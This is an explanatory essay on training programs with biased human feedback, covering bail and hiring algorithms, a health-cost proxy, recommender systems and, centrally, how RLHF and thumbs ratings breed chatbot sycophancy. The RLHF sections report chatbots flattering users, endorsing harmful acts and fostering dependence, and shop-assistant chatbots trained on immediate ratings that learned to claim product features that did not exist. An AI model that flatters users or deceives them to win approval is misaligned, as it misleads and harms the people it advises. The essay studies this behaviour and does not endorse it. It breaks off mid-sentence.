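Before a trial, American judges decide whether to jail or release a defendant based on what they expect the defendant to do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a program on defendants' later conduct instead of on judges' decisions, but they could observe this conduct only for defendants whom judges had released.

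Suppose that judges release young defendants whose families come to court and jail those who appear alone, but the case files do not mention families. If 15% of the released defendants miss their trial, a program trained on these files will predict 15% for every young defendant. Of those jailed, 40% might have missed their trial if released, but a court that followed the program would release them too.

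The researchers reduced this problem by comparing strict and lenient judges, who received cases more or less at random. If lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80, for example, the program picks the 10 riskiest of the lenient judges' 90 to jail. The other 80 were all released and their conduct was recorded, so the researchers can compare it directly with the conduct of the 80 whom the strict judges released. In one policy simulation, the program's choices reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

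Mullainathan describes judges who release many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones, and who treat similar cases differently from day to day. A program trained on their decisions would average out the daily variation but repeat the errors the judges share. Some apparent errors may be deliberate, though, because a judge may care about things the program doesn't predict, such as whether a defendant has children at home.

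Doctors' decisions about whom to test for a heart attack show a similar pattern. Mullainathan and Obermeyer, in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, compared those decisions with a program's estimates of risk, then used patients' later health to check whether the doctors had judged the risk better. They found that doctors tested many low-risk patients who did not benefit and left many high-risk patients untested. A program trained to predict when a doctor would order a test would reproduce both mistakes.

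### Hiring

Experts' inconsistency can allow a program to correct their bias. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) models a recruiter who prefers the weaker of two types of candidate but sometimes picks the stronger type on a whim. The data show who received an offer, but not whether the other candidates failed the interview or never had one.

Suppose the stronger type passes 60% of interviews and the weaker type 30%. If the recruiter picks the stronger type for an interview 20% of the time, 12% of all strong candidates receive offers (0.2 × 0.6), compared with 24% of weak ones (0.8 × 0.3), and a program trained on these offers will learn to prefer the weaker type. If the recruiter picks the stronger type 40% of the time, the figures are 24% and 18%, and the program will learn to prefer the stronger type. It would rank the types correctly in both cases if the data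 also recorded who had been interviewed.

Cowgill then ran a field experiment at a large company hiring software engineers. A program trained to predict who would pass the company's interviews overrode human screeners in randomly chosen cases. Candidates whom only the program had picked were 14% more likely to pass a double-blind interview and get an offer than those whom both had picked. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. They also included more women, members of racial minorities and people without a referral. Training on past human decisions therefore doesn't always make hiring less fair, though this program learned from interview results, not the screeners' choices.

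Amazon's abandoned hiring tool is more famous, but the cause of its bias is less certain. It penalised résumés that contained words such as "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It could have learned this from recruiters' prejudice, as most people concluded, but Isley and colleagues point out that it could also have happened if every past decision was fair. If male applicants more often had some useful experience that the program could not read from a résumé, "women's" would have been a sign that an applicant lacked it. The same thing happened in reverse with the master's applications. Before the researchers altered any scores, the model favoured the female versions by about 0.6 points, and this bias almost disappeared when they gave a model more information about the applicants. Deciding between the explanations for Amazon's tool would require the original data and a measure of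 how well people did the job.

### Health costs

Programs can also harm people because their designers chose the wrong thing to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, examined a program that health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The program predicted future costs as a stand-in for future illness. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that cost summarizes people's needs efficiently and is available in many datasets. But Black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on them than on equally ill white patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Correcting this would have raised Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

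The error came from using the cost of care as a proxy for illness, not from cognitive bias in the labels. The bills were accurate, and more careful or better-rested clerks would have recorded the same amounts. Prejudice among doctors may have contributed to the unequal access, as would differences in insurance, but the program would have made the same error whatever the cause. The remedy was to predict something more closely tied to illness than cost.

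Diagnoses can mislead in the same way, because people who rarely see a doctor are less likely to be diagnosed. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury all predicted stroke. All three are signs that a person uses a lot of health care, but none is relevant to the risk of stroke.

### Harm from systems in use

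The health cost program is the best-documented case here of harm from a system in use. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* describes the program as typical of an industry whose programs affect millions of patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes, however, that the measurements came from a single academic medical centre. The case also provides little evidence about what happens when programs learn from experts' lapses. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues acknowledge that they have less direct evidence of real-world consequences for automated expertise than for feeds, where they cite own-group bias on Facebook.

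An older case fits the theory better. In the 1980s, a British medical school built a program from its past admissions files and used it to sort applicants. According to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), the program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background. The British Medical Journal concluded that the program was "merely reflecting" bias already in the system. The program therefore treated these applicants worse than it should have, but perhaps no worse than people had when they sorted the files.

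Newer systems often learn from several sources at once, which makes harm harder to trace. In an experiment described in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, leading language models favoured female applicants and disadvantaged Black men with identical qualifications. The models were therefore not simply copying a traditional preference for men. The experiment did not follow real applicants, so it does not show how many people lost a job.

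In medicine, developers have begun to replace clinicians' labels with scores from other AI systems, which don't get tired but may have systematic errors of their own. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) reviews several models trained this way. None of the studies compared the two kinds of label in a prospective trial with independent clinical measures. The closest compared physician-revised rubrics to automatically drafted ones, and tested the resulting models only on benchmarks. The review recommends that developers who want to replace clinicians' labels train two otherwise identical models, one on each kind of label, and compare them. Hospitals that buy a finished model cannot do this, so the review advises them to ask the vendor where the labels came from.

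## Chatbots trained on users' approval

Programs cannot check the answers to most questions that people ask chatbots, so the companies that build chatbots also train them on human judgements. Paid raters compare pairs of answers, and users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. A user who approves of bad advice may also follow it and be harmed.

### From comparisons to a reward

Engineers call the usual method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They start with a language model that can already imitate good answers, and then take three steps:

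1. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer.
2. Engineers fit a reward model, a program that scores answers, so that its scores predict the raters' picks.
3. Engineers adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely, while keeping it fairly close to the original model.

To fit the reward model, they usually assume the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

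P(raters pick A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If raters pick A half the time, the two scores are equal. If they pick it 73% of the time, A scores 1 point more than B.

Suppose a user says that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, which is false. One answer corrects the user and the other agrees. On reflection, raters would value the correction 1 point more, and so would pick it 73% of the time. But if they also enjoy agreement, that adds b points to the agreeing answer. They then pick the correction only 60% of the time if b is 0.6, and 38% if b is 1.5. The reward model learns only from these picks, so when b is 1.5 it scores the agreeing answer half a point higher.

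Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens next. Sycophancy here means affirming what a user believes even when it is wrong. In the standard theory, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(k × gap), where the gap is how much more the agreeing answer scores and k is how hard training pushes toward high scores. If the original model agreed with the false claim 30% of the time, the results are:

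| Raters' liking for agreement (b) | Score gap | Agrees after light training (k = 1) | Agrees after heavy training (k = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 14% | 1% |
| 0.6 | −0.4 | 22% | 8% |
| 1.5 | +0.5 | 41% | 76% |

If raters only mildly like agreement, training still makes the chatbot more honest than it was. After heavy training, however, it endorses the user's false claim about ten times as often as it would with unbiased raters. Training makes sycophancy worse only when raters value agreement more than accuracy. Even then, there is little sycophancy to amplify if the original model almost never agrees with the claim.

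Training can make a chatbot agree with users more often even when agreeing answers score lower on average. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while 19 in 20 agreeing answers score 0 and the other is so charming that it scores 3, giving agreeing answers an average of 0.15. Light training (k = 0.5) lowers agreement from 30% to 28%, but harder training (k = 2) raises it to 77%, because the chatbot learns to produce the charming answers. An engineer who checked only the average scores, or stopped after a short trial, would wrongly expect harder training to reduce agreement. In their computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that score gaps in favour of agreement were common, and that such gaps changed behaviour in every set-up they tried.

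None of this applies when a program can check the answer, as with a mathematical proof or code that has to pass tests. Companies now also train chatbots on text they generate from written principles. But human feedback is still central, especially for questions about how to live, which no program can check.

### Agreement, length and confidence in real ratings

Real raters do seem to prefer agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises an earlier analysis of existing comparison data, which found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. The paper itself proposes an audit to check whether raters' own states affect their ratings, as fatigue can affect a radiologist's reports.

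Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy defines the term more broadly, to cover any tailoring of answers to quirks in the people who judge them. That would include padding answers for raters who like length. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) offers only weak evidence that users prefer longer answers. Messages that users of a health-coaching chatbot rated 4 or 5 averaged 2,123 characters, compared with 1,275 for those they rated 1 or 2, but the correlation between length and rating was only 0.07, so length accounted for about half of one percent of the variation. Speed had a stronger association with ratings, so a reward model fitted to them would favor answers that came from a fast server. Replies that arrived within 10 seconds had an average rating of 4.25, compared with 3.98 for those that took more than 30 seconds.

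A preference for confident answers is harder to classify as a bias. Confident people are often right, so a rater who cannot check an answer may sensibly treat a confident tone as a sign that it is correct. But once training rewards that tone, a chatbot can sound confident whether or not it is right, so its tone no longer indicates whether the answer is correct.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

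OpenAI has described a case in which approval ratings probably changed the behaviour of ChatGPT, its chatbot, which hundreds of millions of people used. On 24 April 2025 the company began releasing an update to its GPT-4o model, and it finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the chatbot's standing instructions late that night, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

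The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

A small change in weights could do this. Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. With 30% of the weight on thumbs, the candid answer wins by 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, but with 40% it loses by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

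Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and in A/B tests the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone. Nobody flagged sycophancy explicitly, and OpenAI had no test for it in its launch process, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' impressions and launched the new version.

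OpenAI has since said that it will block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some versions early. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also said it would change its training techniques to steer the model away from flattery.

This episode is good evidence that a company can soon regret a change that did well in user ratings and A/B tests. It is less certain that the thumbs ratings caused the problem. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and has not published the obvious check, which is to train the same update without the thumbs signal. The episode also doesn't show how users would have rated the new version after a month.

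### Flattering advice about conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested whether the answers people rate highly are good for them. They first found that 11 chatbots endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often, on average, than people did. They also tested the chatbots on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the chatbots sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

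The human rate for the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers selected posts that the community had condemned. The chatbots also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful acts such as forging a signature, but this figure excludes replies that neither endorsed nor rejected the act. For a typical model, only 1,432 of 6,560 replies did either, so explicit endorsements made up roughly a tenth of all its replies. The researchers reported similar results when they counted implicit endorsement.

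They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict adapted from the Reddit forum, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. One experiment also varied whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and the other whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the last, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a flattering or a critical chatbot, over eight rounds. The table gives the effect of flattery in points on a seven-point scale:

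| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to return for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also trusted the flattering replies more. In letters to the other person, 50% of those who received flattery apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who received criticism. A reward model fitted to the quality ratings would therefore give higher scores to the replies that made people less willing to put things right.

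The experiments had no neutral condition because participants tended to read replies meant to be neutral as quiet approval. Part of each difference may therefore come from the critical chatbot making people more doubtful, and the results cannot show that flattery leaves people worse off than no advice. It is also unclear who was in the wrong in the participants' own conflicts. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they deliberately asked for ambiguous, fairly low-stakes disputes, so some of the people who felt less need to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem, but participants had no real relationships at stake in them.

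### Liking a companion and wanting it

Studying how people feel about a chatbot they use every day takes more than a single conversation. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity, controlled how friendly the chatbot was. The five versions ranged from one that was cold and formal to one that claimed to have feelings and tried to build a relationship. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions a month later.

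In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the advantage had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to like the cold versions more. People never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful. Companies usually collect comparisons from single encounters, when the advantage of a friendly manner is largest.

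Meanwhile, signs of attachment grew. Participants' ratings of how sad they felt when conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week on average, and somewhat faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Those versions also raised people's intention to seek AI companionship in future by 5.8 points, but had no detectable effect on emotional or social health after a month. Talking about emotional topics instead of politics left people's emotional health slightly worse, by 0.06 standard deviations.

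Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting diverging from liking, a pattern that psychologists associate with dependence. They report that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. That is below the roughly 28% expected by chance if the two had changed independently, since wanting rose for about 68% of participants and liking fell for about 41%.

The comparison between the randomly assigned versions is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern, and among people who also discussed emotional topics, it was about one more for every 11. These effects are modest, and sadness at saying goodbye is an indirect measure of wanting, since much of its rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access.

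Engagement and attachment both peaked at a moderate friendliness setting, and people disliked the most effusive version. Among 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, friendliness rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was a little over halfway from the unmodified model to the setting people found most appealing.

### How users rate conversations that weaken their judgement

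Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has looked for related problems in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgements, or take over decisions that depend on the user's values. In severe cases, Claude agreed that strangers were persecuting the user, called a partner "toxic", or wrote romantic messages that the user seemed to send word for word.

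According to Anthropic's summary, about one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, one in 2,100 to replace the user's judgements, and one in 6,000 to take over the user's decisions. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these. The classifiers came within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient test because there were only four levels. Users mostly asked for these responses, with questions such as "am I wrong?" and "what should I do?"

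The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumb up or down. In all three categories, conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm had higher approval than average. Approval was below average when users seemed to have acted on a script or a moral verdict from Claude, but still above average when they had adopted a false belief.

The low ratings after people had acted are less informative than they seem, because the classifiers identified many of those cases by the user's expressions of regret. Someone who writes "it wasn't me" about a message they sent is unlikely to press thumbs-up. The high ratings are more informative, but they come only from users who chose to give feedback, and nobody knows how those users would have rated a more cautious answer.

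Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would push a chatbot toward such answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite them, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 answers to each, and used a reward model to select the best. The share of harmful answers changed little. The reward model came from training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless, so it reflected more than users' approval. A reward model trained only on thumbs ratings would probably have done worse. But one that reliably protected users' judgement would have lowered the share.

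These are among the most recent results on how chatbots behave in use. About 60% of the December conversations were with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Cheng and colleagues tested older models, including GPT-4o. Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined over successive generations of its models without disappearing, but moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Both can be true, because people may have brought more personal problems to Claude as they got used to it, and fewer users would have had reason to send feedback about plain mistakes as those became rarer.

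### Feedback in hindsight

If immediate approval is misleading, a company could ask users to rate the advice again once they know how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *RLHS* why this should help. Someone who rates advice immediately has to predict its results, and the prediction depends on what the chatbot has just said. The chatbot can therefore get a high rating either by giving good advice or by making the user too optimistic. If the user rates the advice after seeing the outcome, false optimism no longer raises the rating.

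Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and sometimes harmful, so the researchers simulated them. They trained chatbots that acted as shop assistants and could see the features of three products, which the customer could not. A larger language model played the customer, chose a product and rated the service, either immediately or after learning whether the product met the customer's needs. The simulated outcomes may be inaccurate, but the errors do not depend on what the chatbot says, so the chatbot gains nothing by lying.

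Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with the trained chatbots in ten scenarios, half with each kind. They scored a purchase −1 if it lacked a required feature. Otherwise, the closer its price was to that of the cheapest suitable product, the higher it scored, up to 1. Buying nothing scored 0.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction at once (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
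| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Returned the product | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test measuring customers' immediate satisfaction would have found no difference between the chatbots, or slightly favoured the worse one. That chatbot left its customers worse off, on average, than if they had bought nothing, partly because it had learned to claim features that the products lacked.

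Hindsight training suits shopping because customers soon find out whether a television has the right resolution. But after a quarrel, a friendship may fade over a year, and the user may never connect this with a chatbot's advice not to apologise. Claude users who adopted false beliefs kept approving of the conversations even after they seemed to have acted on those beliefs, so asking them again would not have corrected the feedback. Hindsight training on shopping also did little to reduce flattery. On one benchmark, the sycophancy score, where lower is better, was 0.685 for the original model, 0.700 for the version trained on immediate ratings, and 0.667 for the version trained on hindsight.

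### Bias, ignorance and a liking for warmth

The shoppers misjudged the chatbot because they did not know what the products could do and its answers misled them, not because of any significant cognitive bias. Showing them the specifications would have corrected their ratings. When raters approve of a wrong answer because they cannot check it, the remedy is better information or more expert raters, and more time to think would not help much.

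The conflict experiments come closer to showing a cognitive bias. Participants read about behaviour that a crowd of strangers had condemned, yet felt more in the right when a reply took their side. People tend to accept support for their own position too easily, and the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. But some of the effect may have come from misplaced trust. It is reasonable to feel reassured when an impartial adviser says you did nothing wrong, and flattery had a larger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. They may not have known how often chatbots take the user's side. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought it came from an AI rather than a person, but knowing that it came from an AI did not protect them from the effect.

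A better test would have the same people rate replies to their own conflict and to a stranger's, with the same facts available. If they approved of flattery only when it was about them, neither missing facts nor a general preference for kind answers could explain the difference.

Liking a warm tone is not a mistake. In the experiment that varied tone and flattery separately, warmth had no significant effect on whether people felt they were in the right or wanted to make amends, so a company could train its chatbot to disagree and still keep its manner friendly. Kirk and colleagues found that conversations with the friendlier versions also left people in a slightly better mood, at least for a while, although people's first reactions overstated how much they would enjoy the friendliness later. A reward model fitted to ratings from the fourth week would still score a warm chatbot higher, but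 by a smaller margin.

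## Recovering what people want from biased choices

Ratings from a fourth week of conversations are a better guide to what people want from a chatbot than ratings from the first day, but they are still behaviour, and a company has to infer from them what users want. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues compare this inversion problem to a submarine's sonar. The commander wants to know what is outside, but the instruments record only how long each pulse of sound takes to return. Converting that time into a distance requires the speed of sound, which depends on the water's temperature, pressure and salinity. If an echo returns after two seconds, the object is 1,500 metres away if sound travels at 1,500 metres a second, but 1,450 metres away if it travels at 1,450. After thousands more echoes a program could predict the next one very accurately, yet the distance would be as uncertain as before, because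 the speed of sound in the water would still be unknown.

To infer what people want from their clicks on a feed, we need to know how wanting something leads to clicking on it. More click data makes the next click easier to predict, but it doesn't show us how wants lead to clicks.

### Different wishes behind the same choices

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that the problem remains even with unlimited data. The paper models a person as a set of preferences and a decision rule that turns those preferences into behaviour. Even if an observer knew what the person would do in every situation, any set of preferences could explain that behaviour when combined with a suitable decision rule.

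Take Mira, the hypothetical user who watches videos late at night. At six she chooses an early night over the videos, and at eleven she chooses the videos. All these pairs predict exactly that:

| What Mira wants | How she decides | Assumption that would select this pair |
|---|---|---|
| The early night | Well at six, but at eleven she overweights the present | People choose best when they plan ahead |
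| The videos | Well at eleven, but at six she underestimates the pleasure | People choose best with the options in front of them |
| The early night at six, the videos at eleven | She always picks what she wants at the time | People never choose against their wishes |
| The videos at six, the early night at eleven | She always picks what she wants least | People always defeat their own wishes |
| Neither | She follows a fixed routine | Wishes play no part in choices |

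Scientists often prefer the simplest of several theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any pair has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The last three rows of the table barely exceed that minimum. For the fixed routine, for example, the program lists what Mira does and adds that she wants nothing. A realistic account is longer because it must also specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a realistic account from its mirror image, in which Mira has the opposite wishes and always works against them, because the mirror image needs only a couple of extra minus signs.

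The claim that realistic accounts are longer is argued rather than proved, and program lengths depend on the programming language. The theorem also covers decision rules that nobody would take seriously. People regularly judge each other's mistakes and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share "normative assumptions", which are assumptions they did not learn from observation. Assuming that people at least sometimes act on their wishes rules out the last two rows of the table. Choosing among the other three depends on whether the plan or the behaviour should count, an old dispute that viewing data cannot settle.

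*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the difficulty arises even without such strange decision rules. In its model, the user learns from experience but misperceives some of it. Suppose Mira enjoys 40% of a channel's videos but counts a third of the disappointing ones as good. She will come to think that 60% of them are good (0.4 + 0.6/3 = 0.6), and will behave exactly like an accurate viewer who enjoys 60%. No amount of data on their choices would let an observer tell the two viewers apart.

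Biechy and colleagues propose testing for bias by changing what people see and observing how they respond. Some people discount bad experiences more heavily the more they already like something, which is a form of confirmation bias. If a platform showed such a viewer a run of bad videos, they would stay, while a viewer who judged the videos accurately would give up. The test can fail when the misperception does not depend on what the viewer already believes. It is also better suited to a laboratory than to a feed, because the platform must know which videos are bad for a viewer and show them deliberately.

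### Why adding objectives is not enough

Engineers often respond to a poor objective by combining several. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues give the example of a route planner that balances driving time against fuel. This works because the planner has a figure for both. But two videos might each have a 5% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a comment and an expected 40 seconds of playing time, even though viewers are glad to have seen one and regret the other. Any weighting of these measures gives the two videos the same score, so adjusting the weights cannot put the better one first.

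Adding a goal such as variety can fail in the same way. People explore too little, so their past choices understate how much they would enjoy something new. A designer who makes recommendations as varied as those choices will reproduce the mistake. Reweighting can help if at least one measure carries information about what users want. The methods below find or create such a measure in different ways.

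### Correcting clicks for position and for temptation

Search engines solved one small inversion problem by allowing for people's tendency to click near the top of the page. The standard correction splits a click into two steps:

P(click) = P(user looks at that place) × P(user clicks after looking)

Dividing a search result's click rate by the chance that a user looks at it gives the click rate it would have if everyone saw it. Engineers can estimate that chance by tracking users' eyes or by showing the same result in different places to randomly chosen users. If 20% of users click on the result in first place and 8% in third, people look at the third place 40% as often as the first.

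Agan and colleagues propose a further correction for the gap between clicks and stated preferences. The platform asks a small sample of users how much they want to see various posts and compares their answers with their clicks. It then predicts the gap for each kind of post and adds it to the score of every post of that kind. The table shows both corrections applied to three invented posts. In this example, everyone looks at the post in first place, and "gap" is the percentage of surveyed users who want such posts minus the percentage who click after looking.

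| Post | Place | Clicks | Chance of looking | Clicks after looking | Gap (points) | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's news | 1 | 20% | 100% | 20% | +4 | 24 |
| A cookery lesson | 2 | 15% | 60% | 25% | +7 | 32 |
| A quarrel | 3 | 12% | 40% | 30% | −18 | 12 |

Ranking by raw clicks puts the friend's news first. Correcting for position reverses the order and puts the quarrel first, because the correction recovers what people would click on, and they click on a quarrel mostly because it tempts them. Only the survey moves the quarrel to the bottom and the cookery lesson to the top. A platform that corrected only for position bias would have made this feed worse.

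The position correction assumes that whether people look at a result depends only on its position. In practice, people also stop looking once they have found something good, and they may click on the top result because they trust the ranking. The correction also makes estimates for low positions sensitive to a few clicks. If only 2% of users look at the twentieth result, one click from a thousand users implies a corrected click rate of 5%, and two clicks imply 10%.

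The survey correction needs few answers because it is estimated for types of user and post, not for each individual one. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues imagine a survey finding that 50-year-olds deeply regret eating more than a handful of crisps a week, while 18-year-old athletes have fewer misgivings. A smart pantry could apply that finding to millions of households that were never surveyed. Agan and colleagues point out that the platform also doesn't have to decide in advance which groups might make biased choices. However, if it used exactly the same features to predict clicks and the gaps between clicks and survey answers, the corrected score would be the predicted survey answer, and the clicks would add nothing. Clicks are useful because there are enough of them to distinguish individual posts, whereas a survey has only enough answers to make estimates for broad types.

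Agan and colleagues did not test their correction. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a related system the company has since built, which trains a model on users' answers to a question in the feed. Users rate how closely a video fits their interests on a five-point scale, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). This improves on asking users to list their interests in advance, because they judge a particular video. But someone who cannot resist quarrels might truthfully say that a video of a quarrel matches their interests, so the question is better at detecting irrelevant videos than tempting ones.

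A correction based on people's stated interests can only be as accurate as their answers. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compares the interests listed in 698 news readers' profiles with what they clicked on. For 77% of readers, the category they clicked on most was among their stated interests. But the overlap between the categories they listed and the ones they read most averaged only 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical lists. Some of the unlisted reading may have been impulsive, and some was surely news that readers were glad to find but had not thought to list. A correction that treated the profile as a complete account of a reader's interests would penalise both kinds of reading.

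How a question is asked can reduce one source of error. When people rate posts one at a time, they can ask for more of everything. Kim and colleagues instead gave participants a fixed number of coins to divide among kinds of post, so asking for more of one kind meant accepting less of another. Participants could still give the answer that sounded respectable, even if it wasn't what they wanted.

### Comparing quick and slow behaviours

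A platform without survey data may still record several behaviours, some more automatic than others. Agan and colleagues suggest measuring how automatic each one is, with questions like those they asked about Facebook. The differences can then be used to estimate what people would do if they reflected fully. A survey answer fits this method as the special case of a behaviour with no automatic bias.

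Suppose psychologists rate likes at 8 out of 10 for automaticity and comments at 4. Users favour posts from their own group by 6 percentage points in likes and 4 points in comments. A straight line through these points reaches 2 points at zero automaticity, so users would still favour their own group a little after careful thought. But other curves also fit both points. If bias levels off by the time automaticity falls to 4, the considered preference could be 4 points, and if bias falls faster below that level, it could be zero.

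Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues identify this as the main obstacle. Psychologists usually predict only the direction of an effect, such as that hurried people stereotype more, but an engineer needs to know how large the effect is at a level of deliberation that nobody has observed. Giving more weight to comments would leave much of the bias in place and give the platform less data, since people take deliberate actions less often.

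The gradient may still be useful as a warning. If people comment on cookery lessons about as readily as they like them, but let videos of quarrels play far more often than they comment on them, then the viewing time for quarrels needs checking. This use still assumes that slower actions are closer to what people want. Replies on X are a counterexample, because people often write them to argue.

### Calibrating on a trusted signal

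A platform can pick one behaviour whose meaning it trusts and use it to interpret the rest, instead of ordering behaviours by speed. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) did this with Twitter notifications in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*. Their trusted behaviour, which they call an anchor, was pressing "See less often" on a notification. They assumed that users never do this to notifications they value.

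In an invented example, suppose users press the button on 4% of the notifications they do not value. If they press it on 0.4% of the notifications they reply to, then 10% of those were unwelcome and 90% were valued. Clicks are harder to interpret, because people often click to find out what a notification is about before rejecting it. If users press the button on 3% of the notifications they click on, the same calculation implies that 75% of those were unwelcome. But users may press the button more often on unwelcome notifications they have clicked on. If they press it on 8% of those, then only 37.5% of the clicked notifications were unwelcome and 62.5% were valued.

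Milli, Belli and Hardt ran into this problem. They fitted their model to three days of notifications covering millions of users, starting from the assumption that users value half of all notifications. The table shows the estimated chance that a user values a notification after each behaviour, depending on whether the model allows for people clicking on or opening a notification before they press the button:

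| Behaviour | Without this link | With this link |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on the notification | 32% | 65% |
| Watches the video | 25% | 77% |
| Follows a link | 32% | 84% |
| Replies | 57% | 93% |

Without the link, watching a video would count as evidence that the user did not want it. The full model also captured combinations that a simple weighted sum would miss. Spending a long time in the app raised the estimate from about 69% to 91% if the user had opened the notification from their phone's home screen. If they had clicked on it while already in the app, a long stay left the estimate almost unchanged, at 64%.

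Besides the anchor, the estimates depend on an assumption about how many notifications users value. To estimate how often people click on things they value, the researchers compared notifications sent at random with ones the algorithm had chosen, and assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. They describe this as a rough heuristic. If the algorithm had learned to choose notifications that people tend to click whether or not they value them, some of the extra clicks would not be due to extra value.

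Their test was also fairly weak. They checked whether the estimates came out in a sensible order, but they had added the missing link after an earlier version gave implausible results, so a plausible order was partly built in. Comparing the estimates with survey answers, as they recommend, would be more convincing. Like X's "Not interested" button, the anchor also misses regret that comes only the next morning.

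### Inferring value from return visits

Regret that people do not express might still show in whether they come back. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, assume that each session makes a person more likely to return for two reasons. A tempting session creates an urge that fades quickly, while a valuable one gives a reason to return that lasts. If s is the time since a past session, the rate at which the person opens the app is

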